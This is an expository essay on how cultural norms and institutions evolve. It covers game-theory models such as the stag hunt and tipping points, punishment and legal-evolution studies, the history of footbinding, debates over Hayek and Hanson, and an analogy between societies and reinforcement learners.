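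In 14 more chains, students also passed on a written theory of the wheel, and the wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and how they are balanced, but most theories covered only one of these or neither. People who inherited a theory about balance mostly built unbalanced wheels and learned little about how the weights' distance from the axle affects speed.

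Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the wheel experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg and reproduced the main results, which they report in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They dispute the lesson drawn from it because the experiment records what people do but not how they think. A team in Lyon that ran its own version gave more credit to people's reasoning about physical objects. Still, nobody needed a correct theory to end up with a fast wheel. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, selective copying of successful solutions is enough.

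People can copy what succeeds only if they can tell what succeeded. The wheel's timer showed everyone the same result within about a minute. The effects of a new inheritance rule may take a generation to appear, and the eldest son and his sisters will probably disagree about whether those effects are good. Molho and colleagues add that a group may have to argue until most members are convinced, and that people who cannot predict payoffs rely more on what others already do. Uncertainty therefore helps keep old rules in place.

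A population also has fewer institutions to compare than tools. A village of 100 people can try 100 designs of fishing hook in a season, but it can usually have only one rule about who owns the river. To see a different rule at work, people have to look at another village, where the river may also be different, which makes it harder to tell what effect the rule has.

The most serious obstacle is that the benefit of following a rule depends on how many others follow it. Unlike a better fishhook, which catches more fish for the first person who uses it, a better rule may do nothing for its first follower or leave that person worse off, in which case selection works against it from the start.

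### How accidents can favour the worse custom

Molho and colleagues describe institutional change in phases. Enough people must first act against their immediate interest to bring their group to a tipping point. The rest of the group then adopts the new rule out of self-interest, and competition between groups may spread it further. In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young analysed what happens in the long run if people make the initial change only by accident.

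The stag hunt is a simple case in which villagers hunt in pairs. Two who both hunt stag get 4 each, a person who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, and a person who hunts stag alone gets 0. If a share p of the village hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which is more than 3 only when p is above 75%. Everyone would be better off if the whole village hunted stag, but in a village of hare hunters, anyone who switches alone drops from 3 to 0.

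Suppose the village has ten hunters. Each season they look at how many people hunted stag last time and choose whatever would have worked better, but each has a 5% chance of doing the opposite by mistake. Three mistakes in one season are enough to end stag hunting, because the seven remaining stag hunters fall short of the 75% needed. This happens about once in 87 seasons. Ending hare hunting takes eight mistakes in one season, which happens about once in 620 million seasons. In the long run, stag hunting is the village's custom in about one season in seven million.

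Young called a state stochastically stable if a population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare. Here only hare hunting qualifies. It prevails because it is safer. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal, hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3 and hunting stag has 2. If the payoff for hunting stag together were above 6, stag hunting would need less than half the village to be the better choice, and mistakes would favour it. A better custom therefore has a long-run advantage only if it is better by enough, which in this game means having more than twice the payoff.

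A large population may take too long to reach its long-run outcome for that outcome to matter. With 100 hunters and the same error rate, stag hunting collapses only when at least 26 people make a mistake in the same season, which happens about once in 365 billion seasons. Such a village will keep whichever custom it started with unless something other than accident intervenes.

The wait is much shorter if people deal mainly with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters live around a lake and each hunts equally often with the person on either side. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare in the same season, each now has one partner who hunts hare, so hunting stag would yield 2 on average, while hunting hare yields 3. The next person along in each direction also has one partner who hunts hare, and so faces the same choice. Hare hunting then spreads around the whole lake, however many people live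 there.

### How many people does it take?

Reformers can break with a custom on purpose, and keep doing so, instead of waiting for accidents. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many such people it takes to change a group's convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on a single name, and the researchers then added people who always typed a different one.

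In five groups, these committed members made up less than 25% of the total, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra committed member was enough to change the outcome.

A committed quarter of a group can be enough to change its convention because people judge from small samples. Centola and colleagues modelled people who choose the name that would have worked best with their last dozen or so partners, and the model correctly predicted 80% of choices. If 25% of a group is committed, the chance that at least seven of a person's last 12 partners were committed is about 1.4%, compared with only 0.07% if 15% is committed. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a small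 difference in the starting numbers can decide whether the switches build up or die out. Simulations of 1,000 people in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* gave a similar range, with committed minorities failing below 19% and succeeding quickly above 25%.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% tipping point is not universal. In their experiment the two names were equally good and nobody was attached to either. The stag hunt would be much harder to tip. A hare hunter who remembers 12 partners would switch only if at least ten of them had hunted stag, and the chance of that is about one in 27,000 when a quarter of the village is committed to stag. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* notes that people who change early are often worse off for it, even when people share reasons to change.

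Tipping points don't favour better rules. In the stag hunt, where everyone does best if all hunt stag, a group of just over a quarter committed to hunting hare could end stag hunting at once, because the rest would then do better with hare too. A campaign's success is therefore evidence of its size and persistence, but only weak evidence that its rule is an improvement.

### Norms as shared signals

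Some norms work by getting people to do different things at the same time, as traffic lights do. In 2019 Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay proposed a theory in which norms are ways of reading a shared signal. Each norm has one part that prescribes what to do on seeing a signal and another that describes what the other person will do. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) restates this theory in the notation of reinforcement learning.

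Suppose two farmers share a ditch. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one takes extra water, that farmer gets 3.5 and the other gets 1. If both take extra, the bank collapses and they get nothing. With no signal to tell the farmers apart, the stable pattern is for each to hold back at random two-thirds of the time, and each averages 2.33.

Now an elder draws one of three lots every morning and privately tells each farmer what to do. If the first lot comes up, the elder tells both to hold back. For the other two lots, the elder tells one farmer to take extra and the other to hold back, with the roles reversed between the two lots. A farmer told to take extra knows that the other is holding back, so obeying yields 3.5 and disobeying yields 3. A farmer told to hold back knows only that the other is equally likely to be doing either, so holding back yields 2 on average and taking extra yields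 1.75. Each farmer does best to obey if the other does, and they average 2.5 when both obey.

Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The elder does not punish anyone, but the scheme depends on each farmer not knowing what the other was told. If the lot called for both to hold back and both knew it, each would be tempted to take extra.

Puelma Touzel used the replicator equation to see whether a population would come to follow such signals. When the signals often told both people to hold back, nearly all starting points led to obedience. When they did so less often, doing the opposite of the signal was also a stable norm, and a sizeable share of starting points led to it. Puelma Touzel also assumed that the signal already exists. If only one farmer listened to the elder while the other went on choosing at random, that farmer would still average 2.33 and so would have no reason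 to start listening.

Shared signals help people reach one of several patterns that were already stable. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* contrasts this with punishment, which changes the payoffs and can make cooperation stable where it was not before.

### Choosing and inheriting punishment in the laboratory

People may find it easier to choose an institution than to build one. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in which subjects repeatedly chose between two groups. Both groups played a public goods game, where everyone gains if all contribute but each person gains more by keeping their own money. Members could punish each other in only one of the groups, and most subjects avoided it at first. Molho and colleagues write that in this and a related experiment, people used information about payoffs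 when they chose, and most eventually moved to the group with punishment, where payoffs were higher. Once there, they conformed to its norms about contributing and punishing.

The experiment shows that people can select a better institution under very favourable conditions. The experimenters had designed both institutions and ran them side by side. Participants could see the payoffs after every round, and anyone could leave. By contrast, a villager who prefers the next valley's courts would have to give up land and relatives to live under them.

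Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested whether punishment could develop in a line of groups with no rival group to join. Between 2009 and 2023 they ran 11 series, each made up of successive "generations" of ten new students. In some series each generation left written advice for the next, and in others a few students came back as "elders". In each of ten rounds, students could contribute up to 50 cents, and the researchers doubled the total and shared it equally. If everyone contributed in full, each person gained 50 cents. If one person gave nothing and the rest contributed in full, that person gained 90 cents and the others gained 40. Each student who chose to punish took 10 cents from everyone who had held back, so it took four punishers to cancel the extra 40 cents a person gained by giving nothing.

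When punishing cost the punisher 1 cent, punishment in all four series first fell to a low level, even where the series had begun with strong advice to punish or with free punishment, and then rose to about four punishers per round. It did not clearly become established when it cost 2 or 5 cents. One more full contribution is worth 10 cents to each member, which may explain the difference. Punishing at 1 cent pays for itself if it has a one in ten chance of producing such a contribution in the next round, but at 5 cents it needs a one in two chance.

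These groups did worse at improving their policy than the Lille chains did at improving a wheel. Punishment reached its lowest point after four to nine generations, then began to rise. Groups earned less than they would have with full contributions and exactly four punishers. Groups that could punish for free sometimes earned less than groups that paid 1 cent, because they punished too much. One elder who called for punishment had no effect on newcomers, but when two did, newcomers' rate of punishing rose from 14% to 38%.

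The students all came from one Californian university, and most contributed generously before punishment developed. A less trusting population might have needed punishment sooner, or might never have managed to organise it.

### Rules that suit the strong

Contributors and free-riders in these games disagreed about punishment, but neither side could impose a rule on the other, as one side often can outside the laboratory. In 2017 Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argued that the design of rules reflects how well competing parties can enforce the versions they prefer.

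Suppose one family farms upstream of another. If they share the water equally, each harvests 50 sacks of grain. If the upstream family takes what it wants first, it harvests 60 and the other family 20. The second rule produces 20 fewer sacks in total, but the upstream family will choose that rule if it controls the irrigation gate. The downstream family could offer 15 sacks a year in return for equal shares of water, which would leave the upstream family with 65 and the downstream family with 35, making both better off. It will do so only if it trusts the upstream family to keep the gate open after receiving the grain.

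As Smith argued, self-interest can also produce rules that help the whole group. For example, herders who each want to protect their own animals may help enforce a ban on theft. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki also predict that rules will change when power changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about what works. In Gürerk and his colleagues' experiment, people moved towards higher payoffs, but the families at the ditch could move from equal shares to the wasteful rule just because one of them took control of the gate.

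### Does litigation improve the law?

Courts leave written records that can be used to test a claim about selection. In common-law countries such as the United States, judges make many rules when deciding cases, and later courts treat those decisions as precedents. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued in 1973 that such rules tend to be economically efficient, meaning they maximise the parties' total gain regardless of who receives it. Paul Rubin and George Priest suggested in 1977 that this could happen even if judges were not aiming for it. *Judge Made Law* (Rubin, 1998) reviews both proposals and their critics.

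Rubin started from the premise that most disputes settle out of court, and only those that don't can change the law. Suppose a rule will cost builders 100 over many future disputes and bring homeowners only 60. The builders would gain more from overturning the rule than the homeowners would from keeping it, so the two sides are less likely to settle. Bad rules therefore reach court more often than good ones.

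If people litigate a bad rule in 30% of years and a good one in 10%, and the court picks between the two by coin toss each time, the bad rule is replaced with a probability of 15% a year and the good rule with a probability of 5%. In the long run, the good rule is in force 75% of the time, even though the judges don't know which rule is better.

This mechanism depends on who goes to court. William Landes and Posner pointed out that a lawsuit can strengthen a bad precedent as well as weaken it. Jack Hirshleifer argued that the law will favour whichever side can more easily organise and pay for litigation, whether or not its preferred rule is efficient. Rubin himself later concluded, with Martin Bailey, that plaintiffs' lawyers had shaped modern tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. By 1998 he accepted that the evolutionary models had not explained why common law would be efficient.

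Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, examined what courts had done with the economic loss rule. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in rain, this rule prevents the owner from suing for negligence just to recover the price of reinstalling them. The owner has to rely on the contract. If the rain ruins the furniture, the owner can sue for negligence. They thought the rule was probably efficient in construction, because builders and owners can agree in advance on who bears which risks.

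The study covered 461 decisions by state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005. Courts applied the rule without exception in about 63% of the cases. In 25% they used a widely accepted exception, such as fraud, and in 12% one that other courts had rejected. If the law was converging on the bare rule, all exceptions should have become rarer. If it was converging on the rule with its accepted exceptions, the disputed ones should have disappeared.

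Neither happened. Exceptions became rarer until the early 1990s and then more common again. The disputed ones fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s and then also rose. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have reported that the law had converged.

Courts also differed by state. Among the states with the most cases, New York's courts made exceptions in 16% of cases and California's in 53%. Exceptions were becoming more common in Florida and less common in California. Economic growth, judges' politics and how states appoint judges did not explain the pattern. Experience seems to have helped, since courts used disputed exceptions less in states with more cases, and less after a state's first ten decisions.

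This is strong evidence against the idea that litigation reliably drives the law towards one efficient rule, at least in this field. It is weaker evidence against the coin-tossing version, which predicts a permanent mixture of good and bad rules. But that version does not explain why the rule spread for two decades and then lost some of its gains, though no change in the construction industry accounts for the reversal.

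Niblett and colleagues studied only one rule, on the disputed border between contract and negligence, and they concede that judges may have known relevant facts that the data leave out. However, the judges, who knew the facts best, were more divided over disputed exceptions. They dissented in 19% of the cases that turned on a disputed exception, compared with 9% of those that turned on an accepted one.

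### When people can see ahead

"Selection" describes change well when rules differ for whatever reason and their results determine which ones last. "Learning" is the better word when people have some idea of how a problem works, use it to pick a rule they have not tried, and revise the idea if the results surprise them. Timing helps to distinguish the two, because selection can favor a rule for its results only after someone has followed it and done well, whereas people with foresight can adopt it before then.

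After a plague of maggot flies in 1923, other states threatened to ban Maine's blueberries. *Cultural evolution and US agricultural institutions* (Hanes and Waring, 2017) describes how cannery owners appointed a committee, which consulted state and federal officials and asked the University of Maine to study the fly. A government scientist devised a way to wash the berries in a revolving mesh tube, which crushed the soft, infested ones so that they fell through. Growers already burned their fields every few years to stimulate growth, and advisers now urged them to burn adjacent fields in the same year so that the flies would find no fruit nearby. This advice came from knowledge of how the fly lives rather than from waiting to see which growers prospered.

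Foresight can help a group make a coordinated change that would almost never happen by accident. Eight of the ten hare hunters could agree one evening to hunt stag in the morning. Foresight can also mislead, as it did when one-sided theories of the wheel narrowed what people tried. Even sound advice does not change each person's incentives. A canner gained by sorting berries whatever the other canners did, and almost all of them had adopted the new method by 1929, although it was slow and expensive. Burning in step with the neighbours, by contrast, required some growers to burn a year early or late and lose part of their crop. That practice became widespread only in the 1970s, about half a century after the advisers first explained why it would work.

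## What cultural evolution maximises, if anything

Maine's blueberry growers knew they were trying to increase the crop they could sell. Nobody chose such a quantity for a society's customs as a whole, but one might exist anyway. Water running downhill has no goal, yet it continually loses height, and anyone can name height as the relevant quantity before the water moves.

A society's customs have an objective function in this sense if someone can name a quantity in advance, calculate it from how common each custom is now, and show that it rises along every possible path until change stops. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function, though they usually reverse its sign so that it falls. It must be named in advance because a historian can always find something that has gone up, and the proof must cover every path because one society may improve by luck.

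### Three games

Average payoff is the obvious candidate for what cultural evolution maximises. In the driving game, if a share p of drivers keep left, the average payoff is p² + (1 − p)². With 60% on the left, it is 0.52. Over two generations of the replicator equation, the share keeping left rises to 69% and then 84%, and the average payoff rises to 0.57 and then 0.72. The average payoff climbs towards 1 from any start except an even split.

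This works because two drivers who meet always get the same payoff, so a change that helps one helps the other. In a stag hunt, the two hunters' payoffs can differ, so a change that helps one may not help the other. If 70% of a village hunts stag at first, the average payoff falls from 2.86 to 2.44, then rises to 3 by the time everyone hunts hare.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defectors do better whatever the mix, so the share of cooperators shrinks. If p is now that share, the average payoff is 1 + 3p − p², which falls from 2.89 at 90% cooperators to 2.25 at 50%, and approaches 1 as cooperators disappear. On average, a cooperator who switches to defecting at 90% gains 1.9 and reduces the other person's payoff by 3.1.

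The share of defectors, however, rises on every path, so the dilemma passes the test with that share as the quantity maximised. With only two variants, some quantity always passes, because a share that moves along a single line under a fixed rule cannot reverse direction. Passing therefore does not show that the process leads to good outcomes.

With three variants a population can cycle, as the simulated rock–paper–scissors players did. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the payoffs of the three strategies always sum to zero, and the average payoff is also zero. Under the continuous replicator equation, the product of the three shares therefore never changes. A population that starts where the simulated one did has a product of 0.035, so it can never reach an equal split, where the product is 0.037, and it keeps returning to its starting point. No quantity that depends only on the shares can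 rise throughout the cycle, because it must return to its starting value when the shares do.

Other populations settle on a mixture of strategies. *A Model of Cultural Evolution in the Context of Strategic Conflict* (Perepelitsa, 2021) uses a game in which two hawks who meet get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk who meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0. If nearly everyone is a dove, the average payoff is close to 1. Hawks then spread until they are half the population, and the average drops to 0.5. The distance that Harper measured between a population and a stable mixture shrinks throughout, so its negative is an objective function here. But it measures only how close the population is to the stable mixture, where the average payoff is about half what it was at the start.

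### What Fisher's theorem guarantees

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which people often take to mean that selection makes a population ever fitter. In its simplest form, the theorem is that selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. In the village that taught norms A and B, teaching success had an average of 0.55 and a variance of 0.01. Dividing the variance by the average gives a gain of 0.018 over one generation, which raises average teaching success from 55% to 56.8%.

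A variance cannot be negative, so this contribution never lowers the average. But the theorem covers only the effect of changing shares with each variant's fitness held constant, as George Price clarified in 1972. If fitness depends on what other people do, the changing shares alter fitness too, and the theorem puts no limit on that second effect.

The prisoner's dilemma shows both effects. When 90% of the population cooperates, the variance in payoff is 0.325, so selection raises the average payoff at that rate. But cooperators are also becoming scarcer, which reduces everyone's payoff and lowers the average at a rate of 0.530. The net change is −0.205. Fisher's theorem holds at every moment, even as the average payoff steadily falls. This example supports Harper's description of the theorem as a mathematical fact that happens to model evolution, rather than a fact about natural selection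 itself.

### A population that grows too fast to learn

People who can learn for themselves might escape such outcomes. Perepelitsa imagines an island of statisticians who play a game whenever they meet. Each keeps a record of opponents' past moves and plays whatever would do best against it. Those with higher payoffs have more children, and each child inherits an exact copy of the parent's record.

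In one simulation, the islanders play rock–paper–scissors, and the number of games stays fixed as the population grows, so each islander plays less often. At the start, 72% play paper, 25% play scissors and 3% play rock. Scissors beats paper, so the scissors players multiply. The few rock players notice how common paper is and switch to scissors. Eventually almost everyone plays scissors. A single rock player would now win nearly every game, but nobody learns this because the ledgers have almost stopped changing. With Perepelitsa's numbers, all the experience that a family line will ever add has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for the record it started with.

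This population locks into one poor strategy only when reproduction and learning are combined. With reproduction alone it would have cycled, and with learning alone it would have reached an equal split. When Perepelitsa added retaliators to the hawks and doves, the outcome also depended on the relative speed of the two processes. With a reproduction rate of 5 and a learning rate of 1, everyone became a retaliator, for an average payoff of 1. With a reproduction rate of 3, which made learning relatively faster, the same starting population ended up half hawks and half doves, and the average payoff fell to 0.5. Perepelitsa notes that models of this kind have no general quantity that predicts the end state.

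### Footbinding

When people call a custom adaptive, they may mean that it gains adherents (cultural fitness), that its followers leave more descendants (genetic fitness), that groups with it last longer, or that it makes their members' lives better. The custom of having small families spread in Italy even though its followers left fewer descendants. Group survival can also differ from genetic fitness, as when defeated Mae Enga clans broke up but most of their members survived. Footbinding in China was adaptive by some of these measures but not by others.

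*Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) gives the fullest account of footbinding as a convention. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night to mould it to about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful. Complications included ulcers, gangrene and paralysis, and by one estimate Mackie cites, perhaps one girl in ten died.

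The first clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem about a palace dancer. The practice spread from the court to the upper classes and then to most of society, and the ideal foot became smaller over time. By 1835, between 50% and 80% of women had bound feet, depending on the place. Mackie suggests that the practice began because emperors with thousands of consorts wanted to stop them from escaping or having other men's children. Families just below the court then bound their daughters' feet to win them places there, and lower families did the same to fill the gaps left by women who had married upwards. This account of the origin is the most speculative part of the theory.

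By then, on Mackie's account, families were following a convention. Parents believed that no respectable man would marry a woman with natural feet, so no family could safely stop alone. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought the practice useless but kept to it for the sake of a proper marriage. The Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665, with severe penalties, and issued another edict in 1847, but neither had any effect.

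In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise supplied husbands for the daughters covered by the first. Larger societies followed in the 1890s, and one of them eventually had 300,000 members. They also publicised the harm done by binding and the fact that the rest of the world managed without it. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the proportion bound fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These must be figures for successive groups of girls, since many women bound before 1889 were still alive in 1919.)

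Mackie explains the speed with a diagram, illustrated here with invented numbers. Let x be the share of families that choose natural feet, and let 0 represent the prospects of a daughter with bound feet when every family binds.

| | Before the campaign | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of binding | 2x | 2x − 1 |
| Value of natural feet | 10x − 3 | 10x − 2 |
| Share at which a pledge group is no worse off than if everyone bound | 30% | 10% |
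| Share at which natural feet become the better choice for any family | 37.5% | 12.5% |

Before the campaign, a group of 30% could stop footbinding together without loss. A member could still gain by breaking the promise, because binding would be worth 0.6. Making the pledge public helped prevent this, since breaking it damaged the family's honour. Information about the harm then lowers the tipping point to 12.5%, which the group already exceeds, so everyone else follows.

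A convention of this kind can persist after most people stop approving of it. Mackie applies the same model to female genital cutting and cites a 1980 survey of Somali university students in which 60% of the women wanted to abolish it, but 66% planned it for their own daughters.

### Marriage or spinning?

Later surveys have weakened parts of Mackie's explanation. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) draws on the marriages of 7,314 rural women. In most regions, girls with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry into a wealthier household, although in Sichuan they were. About 99% of the women interviewed had married, but only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet, so unbound feet did not rule out marriage by then.

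Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips (2018), in *Economic correlates of footbinding*, found instead that binding was associated with girls' handicraft work, especially spinning and other work for sale or exchange. Girls who knew of a government ban were no less likely to have bound feet. According to *How moral progress happens*, a review of the rival explanations, one study found that girls who did handwork for income had 2.1 times the odds of having bound feet, and that binding continued about five years longer among them. On this view, painful feet kept girls at the spinning wheel, and the practice faded when factory cloth made their work less valuable. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, combine the two explanations. In their theory, competition for husbands encouraged binding, and the loss of women's labour discouraged it.

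The marriage survey cannot show what would have happened to a girl with natural feet in 1850, because the women in it married after the convention had begun to fail. Women interviewed by the anthropologist Hill Gates almost never recalled any campaign against binding. This is evidence against the pledge societies' influence, whereas ignorance of government bans is not. Mackie replied that the campaigns could have reached villages indirectly, through the example of the elite. The most likely interpretation is that the pledges mattered most in the cities and the value of girls' work in the countryside.

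Under either explanation, footbinding had high cultural fitness for centuries and was terrible for the girls. It probably did not serve most families' genetic fitness either. Mackie argues that an emperor could have more children of his own by hobbling his consorts, whereas an ordinary couple had little infidelity to fear and lost some of the wife's fertility, work and years of life. The emperor's genetic fitness therefore conflicted with his consorts' well-being. The custom's persistence did not depend on group survival either. The Ming state, under which footbinding became normal, fell to the Manchus in 1644, and the custom continued for more than 250 years although the Manchus opposed it.

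### Hayek's case for rules that have survived

A custom that lasted for most of a thousand years is awkward for the argument that long survival is a recommendation. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known version of that argument, and one can set it out in five steps:

1. The knowledge needed to choose good rules is scattered among millions of people, so nobody can tell in advance which rules will work best.
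2. People arrived at most of their present rules through a long process of trial and error rather than by design.
3. In that process, groups with more effective rules displaced other groups or attracted imitators.
4. The surviving rules therefore store the results of trials that nobody now remembers, which is why *Hayek's Implicit Economics* describes institutions in his later work as "repositories of social learning".
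5. A planner who replaces the rules wholesale discards this knowledge and has no way to recover it.

Vanberg (1994), in *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought*, attacks the third step. Hayek wrote of "the survival of the successful", but this phrase is empty if success just means survival. The argument needs a factual claim about which properties help a rule to survive, and a separate claim that those properties are good for people. Vanberg compares this to a tennis tournament, where we can predict what sort of player will win if we know the rules of tennis, but not if we know only that there is a contest.

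Hayek sometimes made the factual claim that cultural evolution increases population, writing that our rules were "shaped mainly by their suitability for increasing our numbers". He did not claim that this made the results good, and remarked that cockroaches have also lasted a long time.

Footbinding also casts doubt on the second step. Mackie describes a "belief trap", a belief that people cannot revise because testing it would be too risky. A mother who thought that natural feet would leave her daughter unmarried could test this only by risking her daughter's future. Generations could pass without anyone testing the belief, and because punishment can sustain almost any norm, many other rules may have gone untested too. If footbinding passed on any knowledge, it was about how to live with other people's expectations, or how to keep a child at work spinning thread.

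Vanberg himself offers the best defence of Hayek. He reads the argument as conditional, modelled on Hayek's account of markets. Competition between firms serves customers only when law prevents violence and fraud and lets newcomers enter. Likewise, competition between rules would serve the people who live under them only within a suitable framework, which legislators may have to design. This reading fits Hayek's statement that he opposed "exclusive, monopolistic power to experiment", not experiments themselves. It also allows for piecemeal reform and for one legislature to try a new rule while others keep the old one.

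The defence succeeds, but it gives up most of what made the original argument attractive to traditionalists, because few old customs competed under such conditions. Conquest, famine and parental authority selected many of them, and a six-year-old girl could not leave to escape a custom her parents imposed. *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual* calls selection between groups a potentially very harmful "hard test", and recommends that people use reason to evaluate rules so that groups don't have to fail first. A rule's age is still a reason to find out what it does before abolishing it, but this leaves open whether age gives the rule any moral authority.

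### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson has more confidence in the hard test, but worries that it has stopped. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road if steering corrects errors faster than bumps and bends create them. The steering is selection among varied cultures, and the bumps and bends are changing circumstances and random cultural change.

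In Hanson's account, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often destroyed those that went wrong, and circumstances changed slowly. Nation states have since absorbed these cultures, and a single worldwide elite culture now dominates the nations. Cultures now rarely die, circumstances change faster as the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson is concerned with norms that people must share, and he exempts technology and business methods, which one person or firm can vary alone and which are improving at record rates.

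Hanson holds that, in the terms of the Price equation, both the variance and the slope of fitness have shrunk while the other sources of change have grown. Suppose these other sources move a society one step further each generation from the norms that would suit it, and selection then removes a fixed fraction of the gap. The gap settles at four steps if that fraction is a quarter. If the fraction then falls to a fiftieth, the gap slowly widens to fifty steps, and hardly anyone would notice the difference for the first few generations.

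Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility. He expects world population and then the economy to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling every twenty years, would eventually make up most of the world's population. At that rate, today's roughly 400,000 Amish would grow to 13 billion in 300 years. He also lists rising mental illness and drug addiction, excessive regulation, and overspending on medicine and education.

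Fertility is the only item on this list directly connected to selection. The others could have many causes, and Hanson does not show that they are worse where selection is weaker. An article in Mises Wire says he never thoroughly defines cultural decline. The forecast about religious groups also assumes that for centuries their children will stay in the group and have large families, even though the surrounding culture has led most other people to have small ones.

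Hanson's picture of the past is also too favourable. He writes that neighbours quickly replaced a culture that became maladaptive, but the New Guinea estimates suggest that this took many centuries. Footbinding lasted through centuries of war, famine and peasant life. It ended when activists compared China with the rest of the world, which is close to the process that he blames for drift. He could consistently answer that a custom practised by so many millions was not maladaptive in his sense, but that would mean selection can restore adaptive customs without making anyone's life better.

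National differences also persist, as the World Values Survey shows. But Hanson's claim is mainly about elites, whom a survey of the general public may miss. This evidence therefore counts against the strongest version of the claim that there is a single world culture, but not against the weaker one.

The deepest disagreement is about what counts as failure. Hanson suggests that, as selection weakens, people are reverting to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, dominance and work. Most people would call much of that an improvement, even if it makes their group less likely to last. He replies that a lineage has to survive to achieve anything else. That is true of lineages, but ideals can also pass to other people's children, as the preference for small families did. Hanson says that reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection but would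 do severe harm. Rejecting that remedy means putting the well-being of a group's members ahead of the survival of its culture.

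## Which parts of a society correspond to reward, value and policy

Taking the comparison between a society and a reinforcement learner literally requires identifying the society's reward, policy and value function. Norms are an obvious candidate for the policy, and cultural success for the reward. However, people can disagree with Hanson about what counts as cultural success, whereas a reinforcement learner's reward is chosen by an engineer. Traditions and moral feelings might serve as the value function by storing estimates of long-run consequences, and sanctions might be rewards that a society gives its members.

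The value function is the hardest part to match, because it needs a single stream of reward, a time horizon and a learner who corrects its errors. Suppose the hunter who always shares his meat guesses that good standing is worth 15, when it is really worth 20. When he shares, he receives a reward of 2 today and keeps his good standing tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, these add up to 2 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5, so his prediction error is 0.5. If he corrects a tenth of the error each time, his estimate rises first to 15.05 and then gradually towards 20, where the error is zero because 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.

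The hunter holds the estimate, receives the reward and notices the difference between the two. In a society, different people may do these three things, or nobody may do one of them.

### Norms as a policy

Norms correspond fairly well to a policy. The Congolese net hunters' rules about who gets which part of an animal map situations to actions, as a policy does. But a norm is what people think they ought to do, which can differ from the policy they actually follow. A villager who hides meat, for example, is following a policy that breaks the norm. The closest match to a policy is therefore people's behaviour, which norms influence but do not determine.

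A learner also receives all the reward its policy produces, whereas a village's rules give people different tasks and different results. A water rule that is better for the family upstream may be worse for the family downstream, so anyone who says the village's policy has improved must also say for whom.

Even a perfect match here would not show that the village has a value function. The village could be learning like Börgers and Sarin's learner, which changes how often it chooses each option without estimating what the options are worth.

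### Why cultural success is not the reward

A norm can spread much as a rewarded action does, but hardly anyone pursues that spread the way a learner pursues reward. Parents who bound their daughters' feet wanted them to marry respectably or spin more thread, not to make footbinding more common.

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe this gap. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the reward that an agent pursues from the fitness that decides which rewards are good ones for it to have. (This is Satinder Singh, not the Manvir Singh who studied rules and power.) In symbols, the best reward function is

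r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a whole life spent learning from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over the environments in which the agent might find itself.

Their simulated animal lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every time step in which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let the animal learn from each over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised thirst as well as hunger. Under it, a hungry animal received −0.01 per step if it had drunk recently and −0.05 if it was thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on food penalised thirst, though too large a penalty lowered fitness.

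In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes that the agent had to open before it could eat. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for opening a box than for simply being hungry, so the agent kept opening boxes while they were empty and had learned its way around by the time food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating spent most of its time waiting beside one box.

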